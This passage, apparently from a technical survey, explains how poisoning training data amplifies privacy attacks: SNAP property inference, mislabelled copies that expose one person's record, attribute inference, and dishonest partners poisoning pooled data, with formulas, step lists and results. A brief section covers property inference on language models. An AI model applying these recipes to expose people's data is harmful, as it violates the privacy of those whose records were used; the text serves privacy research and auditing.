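which is the number of poisoned records for every honest record in the subgroup with that label. If the model learns the probabilities in its training data, poison changes a score from $\phi$ to

$$\tilde\phi = \log\left[\,r + (1+r)\,e^{\phi}\right].$$

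In an invented example, 90% of the subgroup has the common label and poison makes up 0.4% of the training set. For one record, the clean model gives the wrong label a 10% probability, which is a score of −2.2. If the subgroup makes up 1% of the honest data, $r$ is 0.45 and the score rises to −0.5 (38%). If it makes up 3.5%, $r$ is 0.13 and the score rises only to −1.4 (20%). The predicted label is the same in both cases, so an attacker who saw only labels would learn nothing from this record.

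Poison also makes the scores more alike. Suppose a second record has a clean chance of 2%, or a score of −3.9. Before poisoning, the two records' scores are 1.7 apart. Afterwards, if the subgroup makes up 1% of the data, they are about 0.24 apart, because $r$ sets a minimum for both scores. The curves for the two candidate shares therefore move apart and become narrower. Chaudhari and colleagues found that measured scores closely followed these predictions, and suggest that an attacker use the formula to decide how much poison to add.

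### How well SNAP works

On Adult, a dataset of 48,842 records from the 1994 US census, SNAP distinguished with 96% accuracy between training sets with 1% and 3.5% saleswomen, using a poisoning rate of 0.4%. In the main experiments, a rate of 0.6% was enough to exceed 90% accuracy for all four properties with shares between 1% and 10%. Larger groups needed rates of up to 5% because they contain more clean records, which dilute the poison.

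Chaudhari and colleagues then found a way to attack large groups with less poison. To tell whether white men made up 15% or 30% of the data, they poisoned only records of white men who had never married. The attack reached 90% accuracy with 1% poison instead of 5%. It works if the smaller group is a fairly constant fraction of the larger one, which an attacker has to assume.

Poisoning reduced the models' F1 score, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, by at most 8% in the attacks on large groups. It had little effect at the lower doses.

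The results on photographs were more mixed. The victim's model detected smiles or predicted gender in pictures of celebrities. With 5% poison, SNAP always correctly identified whether 30% or 70% of the people in the training set were men, and it was 99% accurate on the share of older faces. Even with 10% poison, it was only 79% accurate on the share of people wearing earrings. Without poison, its accuracy was 47% for men, 57% for older faces and 40% for earrings, compared with 50% for guessing.

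How much SNAP improves on the 2021 attack is less clear than the headline comparison suggests. Chaudhari and colleagues report that with 3% poison in census data, SNAP identified the share of women with 91% accuracy and the older attack with 57%. In that comparison, SNAP read confidence scores and its rival only labels. They also built a version of SNAP that uses only labels, which makes for a fairer test:

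| Property | Shares compared | Poison | SNAP, labels only | 2021 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 10% and 25% | 3.7% | 100% | 97% |
| Female | 30% and 50% | 4.5% | 98% | 70% |
| Employed in the private sector | 20% and 40% | 1.1% | 94% | 56% |
| White men | 15% and 30% | 5.7% | 95% | 65% |

SNAP still does better in every comparison, but Chaudhari and colleagues chose the amounts of poison to suit SNAP. They also had to rebuild the older attack, with advice from its inventors, because the code was not public. Their version did far worse on gender than the 99% that Chase and colleagues had reported for 3% poison on a similar test, which used shares of 40% and 60%. The older attack evidently depends heavily on the details of the set-up. SNAP's speed advantage is easier to trust. It took 14 seconds, while the older attack took 768.

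The label-only version is also more sensitive to the amount of poison. It needs enough to flip the predictions at the smaller share, but not so much that it also flips them at the larger one. For saleswomen, the formula gave a dose of 1.23% poison, which produced 98% accuracy, and accuracy fell at higher doses. With confidence scores, adding more poison continued to help.

Limiting queries would obstruct SNAP only if the limit were strict. In one test with 5% poison, 100 queries gave the same 92% accuracy as larger numbers. Having to choose the property before training restricts the attacker more. They can sometimes learn about smaller groups within the one they poisoned, but they cannot switch to an unrelated property afterwards.

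### Testing whether a group is present at all

SNAP needs very little poison to test for the *existence* of a property, because no clean records contradict the poisoned ones if the property is absent. Chaudhari and colleagues tested for people born in Germany and workers in protective services in the Adult dataset, and for people of Cuban origin in the larger census dataset. When present, these groups made up between 0.05% and 0.2% of the data. With eight poisoned records, the attacker was right at least 95% of the time for each group, compared with 29% to 62% without poison.

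For this test, the attacker needs only examples of the kind of record they are looking for, whereas membership inference requires the record itself. That weakens Domingo-Ferrer's objection that property inference reveals little about any one person. The objection is strong when the attacker learns that 40% of a large dataset is female, but weaker when the group is so small that the attacker can guess who belongs to it.

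*Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (2025) notes that other researchers have tested for the presence of a property in a training set without poisoning the data, an approach called distributional membership inference.

### Estimating an unknown share

SNAP can search for a subgroup's unknown share of the training data because the smaller the subgroup, the more poisoning shifts the model's scores. The attacker first guesses 50%, trains two shadow models on data with that share and compares their scores with those of the victim's model. If the scores differ, the direction of the difference shows whether the guess was too high or too low. The attacker then rules out half of the range and guesses the middle of the remaining half. The search ends when 95% of the shadow models' scores fall within the range of the victim's, or after six guesses.

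| Property | True share | Estimate without poison | Estimate with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed in construction | 3.0% | 32.6% | 3.1%, with 1% poison |
| Divorced men | 5.4% | 33.7% | 5.8%, with 0.5% poison |
| Black | 10.2% | 17.5% | 10.3%, with 1% poison |
| White men | 43.0% | 31.5% | 45.0%, with 5% poison |
| Female | 52.1% | 30.3% | 50.0%, with 5% poison |

Poisoning turned useless estimates of small groups' shares of the data into good ones. The results for large groups are less convincing, because the search starts from a guess of 50%. The estimate for women was 50%, so the search may have stopped at its starting guess. For people employed in the private sector, who made up 40.0% of the data, the estimate was exactly 50% with 0%, 1% and 3% poison, and became correct only with 5% poison.

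The stated precision of 0.001 is the spacing between the values the search can try, not the size of its errors. Six guesses that each halve the range can only narrow it to a width of about 0.016.

An attacker who does not know the best amount of poison loses little accuracy by adding too much. With ten times the best amount, average estimates were still within 1.5% of the true share of divorced men and 0.9% of the true share of Black people.

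Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that an auditor could use property inference to check, without seeing the data, whether a company trained its model on a fair mix of people. With SNAP, though, the auditor would first have to poison the training data.

### Follow-up work to 2026

Some later research manipulated the starting model instead of the data. In *Manipulating Transfer Learning for Property Inference*, Tian, Suya and colleagues (2023) consider an attacker who publishes a pre-trained image model. The victim keeps its early layers unchanged and trains new ones on top. The attacker has designed the early layers so that some of their outputs are zero unless an image has the property, such as showing a certain person. Training adjusts a connection in proportion to the signal that passes through it, so the connections from those outputs change only if the victim's data includes such images.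 The attacker then looks for signs of that change in the finished model's parameters or answers.

In Tian and colleagues' main results, the attack worked when 10 of 10,000 training images had the property. It had at least a 0.89 chance of scoring a random model trained with such images above one trained without them, compared with at most 0.59 when the starting model was normal. With 100 such images, it separated the two kinds of model perfectly. They acknowledge that a victim could easily detect the simplest version of the attack, and they built a stealthier one. Because the property can be one person's identity, the attack can do the same harm as membership inference.

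Researchers have also combined poisoning with property inference in federated learning, where the honest participants' data may change during training. The survey *Privacy and Fairness in Federated Learning* (2023) describes an attack in which a participant sends poisoned updates that distort the shared model's boundary between classes for records with the target property. The participant can then infer whether and when such records appeared in the others' data.

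For models that generate text or images, attackers have a more direct method than those of Chase and colleagues or SNAP, and it requires no poison. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026) describes it for fine-tuned language models. The attacker prompts the model to write many samples, uses a classifier to mark which of them have the property, and calculates the share that do. In a second method, the attacker trains shadow models on data with known shares of the property and learns how the share affects their outputs. *QuanText* (2026) describes the same counting approach for image generators and notes that it assumes generated samples mirror the private data.

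Counting the samples that a language model has memorized word for word is a poor way to estimate what share of its training set has a given property. According to *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025), these samples tend to be unrepresentative, so the estimates are often wrong.

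## 2022: exposing one person's record with mislabelled copies

Property attacks reveal facts about groups, but in 2022 Tramèr and colleagues showed that poisoning can also expose one person's record. The attacker adds a few mislabelled copies of the record to the training set, and can then use the model's confidence in the right label to tell much more reliably whether the model owner's data included the real record.

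### Why correct copies don't help

Correctly labelled copies make the model confident about the target whether or not the owner has the real record. Tramèr and colleagues therefore try to increase the target's *influence*, which is how much the model's outputs change when the training set includes the target.

In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much correctly labelled copies of a record weaken the attack on it. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with and without each target, and added eight slightly altered copies of it under the right label. They scored the attack by how often it ranked a random member above a random non-member, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect attack scores 1. On the targets that were easiest to detect without copies, the correctly labelled copies lowered the score from 0.55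 to 0.11. Eight copies with a wrong label raised it by 0.24.

They explain the fall by diminishing returns. Once a model fits a record well, one more copy changes little, and the real record is then just one more copy. In a simplified version of their account, which borrows the formula of a standard regression method, adding $k$ correct copies shrinks the average gap between a member's score and a non-member's score to a fraction

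$$\frac{\lambda(1+\lambda)}{(k+\lambda)(k+1+\lambda)}$$

of its original size. Here $\lambda$ describes how strongly the model resists fitting individual records, and a value of about 3.5 fitted their measurements best. One copy then reduces the gap to 64% and eight copies reduce it to 11%. Copies with a wrong label push the model the other way, which leaves the real record with something to correct.

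### A provable case: nearest-neighbour classifiers

Tramèr and colleagues first worked out the idea for a very simple model. A *k-nearest-neighbour classifier* stores its training set and labels an input by a majority vote among the $k$ stored records closest to it. Suppose that $k$ is 5 and the target is a photograph whose correct label is "ship". The attacker adds five records:

- two copies of the photograph labelled "ship";
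- two copies of it labelled "truck";
- one very slightly altered copy, also labelled "truck".

The attacker then uses the classifier to label the original photograph. If the owner's data included it, the five nearest records are the real one and the four exact copies, and "ship" wins by three votes to two. If it didn't, the four exact copies split two to two, and the altered copy's vote makes "truck" the winner by three to two.

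The attacker can therefore determine with certainty from a single predicted label whether the target's record was in the training data, and the same method works for any odd $k$. The proof assumes that no other training record is as close to the target as the altered copy. If the training data included an identical, correctly labelled record from another person, the model would predict "ship" even without the target's record, and the attacker would wrongly conclude that the target's record was present.

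Poisoning is sometimes the only way to succeed. If a record is in the middle of a large cluster whose members all have the same label, removing it does not change the classifier's answer to any query, so an attacker who can only send queries cannot do better than guess. An attacker who also adds the five poisoned records is always right.

Tramèr and colleagues proved a more limited result for *support vector machines*, which separate two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap on either side. Only the records nearest the boundary affect its position. The attacker places a record of the opposite class next to the target. If the target is in the training set, the boundary must pass through the narrow gap between the two records, which the attacker can detect by measuring the poisoned record's distance from the boundary. This works only on targets at the outer edge of their class.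 The proof also assumes that the attacker knows every other training record, far more than the threat model normally allows.

### Turning an ordinary record into an outlier

An attacker has no tied vote to exploit in a neural network. Training is partly random, so it is unlikely that a given output would appear every time the target was in the training data and never when it was absent. Tramèr and colleagues designed the poison by hand because they considered it too difficult to search by computer for the most revealing poison. The search would have to compare the distribution of models trained with the target to the distribution of models trained without it.

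The attack builds on the fact that outliers are the easiest records to detect. For example, CIFAR-10 contains a picture of a bird mislabelled "cat". A model is unlikely to call that bird a cat unless it trained on the picture, so high confidence in "cat" indicates that the picture was in the training data. An attacker cannot change the target's label, but can add mislabelled copies of the target to the training data so that its correct label looks like the mistake.

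Whether a record is an outlier depends on the rest of the training set. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *The Privacy Onion Effect*. When they removed the records most vulnerable to a privacy attack, other records that had been safe became vulnerable to the same attack. A poisoner also changes the rest of the training set, but by adding data.

Privacy audits provide separate evidence that a record is easier to detect when its label conflicts with the rest of the data. In *Detectability without Interference* (2026), auditors planted records in CIFAR-10 and tried to detect them after a single training run. At a false-positive rate of 5%, they found 22% of records with deliberately wrong labels but only 5% of ordinary ones, which is no better than chance. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the figures were 33% and 6%.

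The full attack adds poisoning to LiRA. The attacker picks a wrong label at random and adds between 1 and 16 copies of the target, all with that label, to the victim's training data. The attacker also trains every shadow model on these copies, so that the shadow models resemble the victim's model. The rest of LiRA stays the same, and the scores still measure confidence in the *correct* label.

A photograph of a ship from CIFAR-10 shows the effect. The table gives the range of confidence in "ship" across many models.

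| Mislabelled copies | Real photograph in the training set | Real photograph absent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% to 100% | 99.98% to 100% |
| 16 | 0.4% to 28.5% | 0% to 2.4% |

Without poison, the two ranges are almost identical, because any decent model classifies the ship correctly whether or not it was trained on the photograph. With 16 mislabelled copies, confidence exceeds 2.4% only if the real photograph was in the training set. The ranges still overlap below that point, so the attacker will miss some members.

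Poisoning can make one record matter much more because of how models are usually trained. Liu and colleagues note that a record's push on the model is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the model's confidence in that record's label. A clean model that never trained on the ship is already at least 99.98% confident in its label, so the photograph's initial push would be at most 0.0002. A poisoned model is at most 2.4% confident, so the push is at least 0.976, nearly 5,000 times as large.

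The attack probably also makes the model misclassify the target photograph, whether or not it is in the training set. Even when it is, the poisoned model gives "ship" a probability of less than 30%. If the predicted label is wrong in both cases, an attacker who sees only that label would learn nothing from this query.

### Results on images

Tramèr and colleagues picked 250 targets at random from each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained 128 neural networks, each on a random half of the 50,000 images plus the poison. Each network served in turn as the victim, with the other 127 as shadow models. They used common measures against overfitting, such as randomly flipping and cropping the images.

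On CIFAR-10, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, one mislabelled copy per target multiplied the share of members found by 1.75. Eight copies raised that share from 7% to 59%.

| Dataset | Members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate, without and with poison | False-positive rate when finding half of the members, without and with poison |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7% and 59% | 24% and 0.05% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22% and 69% | 2.5% and 0.025% |

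The improvement matters most when members are rare. On CIFAR-10, if 1% of the candidates are members, about 86% of those the attack flags with eight copies are members, compared with 41% without poison.

Adding more copies usually helps, up to a point. Liu and colleagues tried up to 256 copies per target on CIFAR-10, and the gain in their score levelled off at about 0.30, although they had expected it to fall eventually. The average gap between members and non-members seemed to narrow after about 32 copies, but the scores also became less scattered, which roughly offset the narrowing.

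The effect of mislabelled copies is less predictable on small tables of records. *TabPATE* tested such copies among the examples in a model's prompt. At a 1% false-positive rate, averaged over five datasets, the attack found 17% of members without poison, 37% with 5 copies, 56% with 10 and 75% with 20. Results on individual datasets did not always improve with more poison. There was a setback on the data about blood donors, and on a dataset about vehicles the attack found every member with 10 copies but slightly fewer with 20.

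### Who becomes vulnerable

Poisoning mostly harms people whose records were safe before. Tramèr and colleagues ranked all the CIFAR-10 images by how often LiRA succeeded on them without poison, then compared the top and bottom 5% using newly trained models. To poison the training data, they added four mislabelled copies of each target. Among the images hardest to detect, the share of members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate rose from 0.1%, no better than guessing, to 43%. Among the easiest, the share was already 73% without poison, and poisoning made little difference.

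Having a typical record therefore does not reliably protect a person. Even if a test on a clean model finds little leakage, its owner cannot conclude that the same records would be safe if someone poisoned the training set. Tramèr and colleagues likewise warn that privacy audits may underestimate the risk if they measure leakage only on average records.

Auditors have partly adopted this approach. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) recommends testing a defence on records that imitate the most vulnerable ones, with mislabelled records as a good default. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, records chosen to suit each defence were between 2 and more than 50 times as easy to detect as a random sample. But when the defence used self-supervised learning, in which a model learns mostly from unlabelled data, mislabelled records were no easier to detect than ordinary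 ones, although unusual images were much easier. A poisoner who can change only labels would probably struggle against such a model too.

### Variations on the attack

Using the same wrong label every time matters more than which wrong label is used. With four copies per target, a random wrong label worked slightly better than either the most or the least plausible one. When each copy had a different wrong label, the attack did worse at low false-positive rates than with no poison at all. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the model then spreads its confidence almost evenly over the classes, and one correct record hardly changes that. They found the same pattern in text, where repeating one false continuation before a secret number helped the attack, but varying it made the attack worse.

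They also tried altering the poisoned images, hoping to surround the target with mislabelled neighbours. They added random noise, rotated or shifted the copies, or adjusted the pixels to make a clean model as confident as possible in the correct label. All of these worked less well than mislabelling exact copies.

With enough poison, an attacker hardly needs shadow models, which LiRA uses to correct for differences between records. Sixteen mislabelled copies put the scores of different targets on roughly the same scale, so one threshold works for nearly all of them. On CIFAR-10, a single threshold identified 43% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate, compared with 0.1% without poison. This could matter for very large models, where an attacker may be able to contribute a few records but could not afford to train a comparable model. The attacker would still need a way to choose the threshold.

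An attacker can use a similar image instead of the exact target, though the attack then succeeds somewhat less often. Tramèr and colleagues tested this by using another model to pair each CIFAR-10 image with the one most like it, which often showed the same object from another angle. The victim's training set never contained the similar image, and it contained the real target in half of the cases.

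That result also reveals a weakness, since the attacker cannot be sure which image caused the signal if a similar one can trigger it. Liu and colleagues examined this problem without poisoning, using a membership test set to a 5% false-positive rate on CIFAR-10. When they applied it to images that were absent from the training set but had correctly labelled near-copies in it, the test wrongly called 59% of them members. This confusion may not matter to an attacker who wants to know whether a hospital has any scan of a certain patient, but it matters a great deal to one who wants to prove that a company used a particular file.

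Other people can also use poison to mislead the attack. When Liu and colleagues added correctly labelled near-copies on top of the mislabelled ones, the attack's score was 0.34 lower than without any poison. Someone worried about such an attack could in theory protect their record this way, although the model would still reveal that it had trained on something similar. *What Really is a Member?* (2025) describes poison that causes a test to identify a record as a member when neither the record nor anything close to it was in the training set. The paper also proves that when this poisoning succeeds, the tests that perform best on clean data are the easiest to fool.

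### How much poison the attack needs

Tramèr and colleagues emphasize that eight copies make up only 0.03% of a training set of 25,000 images, but that figure is for one target. They attacked all 250 targets together, so the copies made up about 7% of the model's training data with eight per target and about 14% with sixteen.

With up to 4,000 poisoned images, accuracy on new images fell from 92% to 88%, which means 50% more errors. Tramèr and colleagues call this reduction minimal. Yet elsewhere in the paper they treat a fall from 91% to 87% as serious when it results from a defence that limits each record's loss, and compare it to undoing three years of progress in machine learning.

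The small share still fairly describes an attack on one person. Tramèr and colleagues got similar results with 50 targets, and found that untargeted images were no easier to detect than before. An attack on a single target would presumably have no noticeable effect on accuracy.

The attack doesn't scale well because each candidate needs its own poisoned records. An attacker using ordinary LiRA can test a million candidates with the same shadow models, but adding eight mislabelled copies of each would mean contributing eight million records. The method therefore suits someone who already has a short list of targets. Exposing everyone else's data at once takes a different strategy and a much larger share of the training set.

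### Recovering an unknown attribute

Tramèr and colleagues adapted the attack to attribute inference. They used the Adult census data and a small neural network that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The attacker knew the person's income class and every other field except the one to be inferred, which was gender in the first test and whether the person was married in the second.

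Let $x^0$ and $x^1$ be the two possible versions of the record and $y$ its known label. The best existing attack chose the version with the lower loss. But a model may have a lower loss on one version for reasons unrelated to the person, so Tramèr and colleagues used shadow models to learn what difference in loss to expect.

1. The attacker adds an equal number of mislabelled copies of both versions. For a low earner of unknown gender, half of the copies describe a man and half a woman, and all of them have the label "high earner".
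2. They train shadow models on data that includes the poison and one version of the target, chosen at random.
3. For each shadow model $f$, they calculate the difference in loss between the two versions,

$$d(f) = \ell(f(x^0), y) - \ell(f(x^1), y),$$

   and fit one curve to the models trained on $x^0$ and another to those trained on $x^1$.
4. They calculate the same difference for the victim's model and choose the version whose curve is higher at that point.

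The poison gives both versions a high loss. The real record then lowers the loss on the version that matches it. If $x^1$ describes a woman and the person is a woman, the loss on $x^1$ falls further and $d$ rises. Poisoning only one version would create a large difference in loss regardless of the person's gender.

When inferring gender, the attack with 16 copies per target identified 30% of the women while wrongly labelling 0.1% of the men as women. The existing attack identified 1% of the women at the same error rate. When set to identify half of the women, the new attack mislabelled 1.2% of the men and the existing one mislabelled 39%. Some of this improvement may come from the shadow models, which the existing attack did not use.

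The results for marriage were weaker. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the share of unmarried people identified rose from 4% to 18%.

These numbers are also less reliable than those for images. Tramèr and colleagues attacked 500 people in each of 10 models, for a total of 5,000 guesses, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% means at most five errors. With 16 copies per person, the poison came to 8,000 records, about a quarter of the training set. Their check with fewer targets used images, not this data.

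### Comparison with guessing from correlations

An attribute attack is worthwhile only if it beats guessing without the model. Tramèr and colleagues therefore trained a separate network to predict the missing field from the others, a method called *imputation*. Without poison, the attack on the income model did worse than imputation at guessing gender, but with four or more mislabelled copies it did better.

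Jayaraman and Evans tested such attacks on census records, without poison, and found one reason they do badly. Always guessing the most common race was right 78% of the time. Guessing the race that gave the model the highest confidence in the known label was right 6% of the time, because that method ignores how common each race is. Weighting the model's confidence by each race's probability raised accuracy to 83%, but imputation reached 82% without the model.

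A fair comparison depends on how much data the imputing attacker has. *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (2025) distinguishes *ideal* imputation, which uses data that exactly match the target population, from *practical* imputation, which uses somewhat different data. It argues that an attack only needs to beat practical imputation to show that a model leaks private information, and finds that existing attacks beat it in the most vulnerable groups. Tramèr and colleagues used a stronger baseline. They trained their imputation network on the whole Adult dataset except the 500 targets, so its training data included records that the victim had used. Few real attackers would have such good data, so the advantage from poisoning could be larger in practice.

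However, poisoning has this advantage only when the attacker wants to be nearly certain about a few people. In the marriage test, imputation beat every attack on the model, poisoned or not, once the attacker accepted a false-positive rate above 5%, so it is the better method for making reasonable guesses about everybody.

Mislabelled copies add risk only for people whose data the model trained on, because the copies amplify the effect of the person's own record. Imputation, by contrast, works equally well on people who never gave the owner any data.

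## 2022: exposing a whole class or a partner's whole dataset

An attacker who uses mislabelled copies must choose the targets before training, but one who can supply much more of the data can make many honest records easier to detect at once and decide later which ones to test. Two groups described such attacks in 2022. Tramèr and colleagues considered a partner in a joint project who supplies half of the training data. Chen, Shen and colleagues, in *Amplifying Membership Exposure via Data Poisoning*, considered an attacker who wants to expose one class, such as all the airplane photographs in a collection.

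### A partner who mislabels half of the data

Suppose two hospitals pool their records to train a model, and one of them wants to know whose records the other holds. Tramèr and colleagues simulated this situation with CIFAR-10.

1. The dishonest partner takes 12,500 random images and gives them all the same randomly chosen label, for example "truck".
2. The honest partner contributes 12,500 other images with their usual labels.
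3. The attacker trains shadow models, drawing a new honest dataset each time and always adding the same poison.
4. The attacker runs LiRA on 25,000 images that are not in the poison, half of which the honest partner contributed.

With these numbers, the training set contains about 1,250 ships labelled "ship" and another 1,250 labelled "truck". The features ships share no longer determine the label, so the model's confidence in "ship" for a given photograph depends more on whether it trained on that photograph. The same is true of every class except trucks, because the poison does not contradict their labels.

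At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, poisoning raised the share of the honest partner's records that the attack found, from 9% to 16%. When the attack was set to find half of the records, poisoning cut the false-positive rate from 24% to 3%. At that setting, if half of the candidates are members, as in the experiment, poisoning raises the share of flagged records that are members from 68% to 94%. If only 1% of candidates are members, the share rises from 2% to 14%, so most flagged records are still not members.

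The attack increases each record's exposure much less than mislabelled copies do. Among the 5% of images hardest to detect without poison, it raised the share of members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate from 0.1% to 3.7%. Four mislabelled copies per target had raised that share to 43%. Images that were already easy to detect were about as exposed as before.

Tramèr and colleagues also tried giving each image a random wrong label, or the label of the next class in the list. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, giving every image the same label worked best. Random labels did slightly better against a support vector machine trained on Texas hospital records. On CIFAR-10, unrelated poison, such as handwritten digits or random noise, was less effective than mislabelled images from the same collection, so the attacker needs similar data.

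A small experiment with support vector machines shows more directly how mislabelled data make a model rely on individual records. It uses a white-box attack, however, in which anyone with the model's parameters can read the records that determine its boundary. When the researchers added 200 mislabelled pictures of clothing to 2,000 clean ones, the average number of clean records that a linear model exposed in this way rose from 121 to 512.

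A partner would have trouble hiding this much poison. Even an ideal model would do little better than chance at choosing between "ship" and "truck" for a new ship, so an honest partner who tested the finished model would presumably notice.

### Poisoning one class

Chen and colleagues used less poison and concentrated it on one class. In their *dirty-label* attack, the attacker collects records of the target class, gives each a random wrong label and adds them to the training set. If the target class is airplanes, the training set then contains correctly labelled airplanes and similar airplanes labelled as cats, ships and so on. General features of airplanes cannot separate the two groups, so the model has to overfit on that class, learning details of individual pictures to fit its training data.

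They measured success mainly by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that an attack scores a random member above a random non-member. Adding 1,000 poisoned images to 10,000 clean ones from CIFAR-10 raised the AUC for airplanes from 0.69 to 0.93.

A budget of 10%, or 1,000 poisoned records, is large for one class, since the honest data contained only 1,000 airplanes. In the main experiments, the attacker spread the poison evenly over the ten labels to make it less conspicuous, so about 900 of the poisoned records were mislabelled airplanes and the other 100 were correctly labelled ones. The mislabelled airplanes therefore nearly matched the honest ones in number, much as in the attack by a dishonest partner. Smaller budgets still had some effect. With 100 poisoned records, the average AUC for one type of model rose from 0.60 to 0.71.

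The attacker did not train shadow models. Instead, they used a single threshold on the score

$$M = -(1-p_y)\log p_y - \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \log(1-p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the model's confidence in class $i$ and $y$ is the correct class. The score is zero when the model is certain of the correct class and grows as its confidence moves to wrong ones. A low score therefore suggests membership.

The high AUC makes the attack look stronger than it is. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it identified only 3% to 7% of members on CIFAR-10, depending on the model. Without poison, it identified about 1%, which is no better than guessing. Poisoning therefore improves guesses about airplane images overall, but the attack can seldom support a confident claim about a particular image.

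An additional test with 128 shadow models provides even weaker evidence. The AUC rose less, from 0.58 to 0.69 for one type of model, and the share of members found at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 0.56% to 0.35%. Both shares are below the 1% that guessing would find. An attack with shadow models should not do worse than a simple threshold, so the shadow models may have been a poor match for the victim's. Chen and colleagues still take the rise in AUC as confirmation that poisoning increases the risk.

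The attack also needs poison that closely resembles the honest data. When the attacker used airplane and cat images from STL-10, another photo dataset, as poison, the AUC on CIFAR-10 rose by at most 0.07 and sometimes fell slightly.

### Poison with correct labels

Mislabelled images may never reach the training set because, as Chen and colleagues point out, developers often collect unlabelled pictures from the internet, pay people to label them and filter out apparent mistakes. The researchers therefore designed a *clean-label* attack, in which every poisoned image has the label a person would give it.

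The attack exploits *transfer learning*, in which a developer takes a public model that turns images into lists of numbers, called features, and trains only a small new classifier on them. The attacker must know which public model, or *feature extractor*, the developer uses. To expose airplanes, the attacker takes these steps.

1. Choose an image $x$ from another class, such as a cat, and an airplane $x_{\text{base}}$.
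2. Alter the cat slightly so that its features resemble the airplane's. With $g$ as the feature extractor, this means searching for

$$x^* = \arg\min_{x'} \lVert g(x') - g(x_{\text{base}})\rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

3. Contribute $x^*$ with the label "cat", and repeat with other pairs.

The limit $\varepsilon$ allowed each colour value to change by about 6% of its range. A person still sees a cat, but the classifier receives the features of an airplane with the label "cat", as in the dirty-label attack.

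The table shows average results for one of the five feature extractors tested, ResNet50.

| Dataset | AUC: no poison | AUC: dirty-label | AUC: clean-label | Accuracy: no poison | Accuracy: dirty-label | Accuracy: clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 96.7% | 94.6% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 84.8% | 83.2% | 83.8% |
| STL-10 | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 89.7% | 87.5% | 88.3% |
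| CelebA (faces) | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 74.4% | 69.8% | 71.2% |
| PatchCamelyon (tissue scans) | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 89.1% | 82.0% | 86.2% |

The clean-label attack did nearly as well as the dirty-label one on ordinary photographs but much less well on digits, faces and tissue scans. At a 1% false-positive rate, it identified at most 4% of members on average for any dataset or extractor.

Chen and colleagues call the loss of accuracy slight. With ten classes, it was at most 3.6 percentage points in either attack. With two classes, as for faces and tissue scans, it reached 7.1 points, partly because the budget was one class's worth of records, which in a two-class dataset is half the size of the honest data. A small average loss could also hide a large loss in one class. If a three-point loss came entirely from one of ten equal classes, accuracy on that class would fall by 30 points. Chen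 and colleagues acknowledge that the clean-label attack may escape notice only if nobody examines each class carefully.

Developers can also defeat the clean-label attack unintentionally. If they fine-tune the feature extractor along with the new classifier, the extractor learns to place the altered cats among the other cats, and they become ordinary training data. The AUC for ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 then rose only from 0.58 to 0.59. Fine-tuning helped the dirty-label attack, which reached an AUC of 0.94 and identified 13% of members at a 1% false-positive rate.

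### Influence and overfitting

The two groups explain their results differently. Tramèr and colleagues say that poison increases a record's influence on the model, while Chen and colleagues say that it causes overfitting. The two ideas are closely related. Let $D$ be a training set, $D^{(i)}$ the same set with record $z_i$ replaced by a new one, and $\mathcal{T}$ the training algorithm. One way to measure the influence of $z_i$ is

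$$\ell(\mathcal{T}(D^{(i)}), z_i) - \ell(\mathcal{T}(D), z_i),$$

the extra loss on $z_i$ when the model has not trained on it. The average of this difference over records and training sets is the gap between the loss on new data and the loss on training data. That gap is how Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, define overfitting.

Overfitting is thus average influence, so it helps explain attacks on a whole class or dataset. It explains less about an attack on one person, because a few mislabelled copies of a photograph can greatly increase that photograph's influence while barely changing the average over 25,000 photographs. Yeom and colleagues had already proved that overfitting is sufficient but not necessary for membership inference, although their counterexample required an attacker who tampers with the training algorithm.

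The groups agree that poison works by making honest records look like outliers. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues compare a record's distance to its nearest neighbour in its own class, $d_{\text{in}}$, with its distance to the nearest record of any other class, $d_{\text{out}}$:

$$h = \frac{d_{\text{out}} - d_{\text{in}}}{\min(d_{\text{out}}, d_{\text{in}})}.$$

A low $h$ marks an outlier. If an airplane's nearest fellow airplane is at distance 2 and the nearest image with a different label is at distance 4, its $h$ is 1. Adding a mislabelled airplane at distance 1 lowers it to −1. Measured on features, $h$ fell sharply when the dirty-label attack succeeded against fine-tuned models. It hardly changed in the two attacks that failed, which were the attack with poison from STL-10 and the clean-label attack on fine-tuned models.

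Both explanations also require a model that can fit an unpoisoned record despite contradictory neighbours, as deep networks often can. Feldman and Zhang (2020) note in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* that these networks often fit even outliers and mislabelled records, which means memorizing their labels. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) shows that when data contain many rare kinds of example, a model must memorize some labels to be as accurate as possible, because training cannot distinguish a rare but useful example from a useless outlier. Even so, ordinary measures against overfitting removed most of the effect of Chen and colleagues' poison on CIFAR-10.

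### Secure multiparty computation

Partners who do not trust each other can train a model together using *secure multiparty computation* (MPC). *UTrace* (2024) defines MPC as a way for several parties to compute a result from their combined data while revealing only what can be inferred from the result. In machine learning, the data owners typically split their data into random-looking pieces and send them to a few servers, which train the model without any single server seeing a readable record.

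Cryptographers consider such a protocol secure if it reveals no more than a trusted outsider would by collecting the partners' data, training the model and giving them only the result. But that outsider would accept 12,500 images labelled "truck" and return a model that reveals more about the other partner's data. A poisoner can therefore carry out the attack while following every step of the protocol, and the security proof remains valid.

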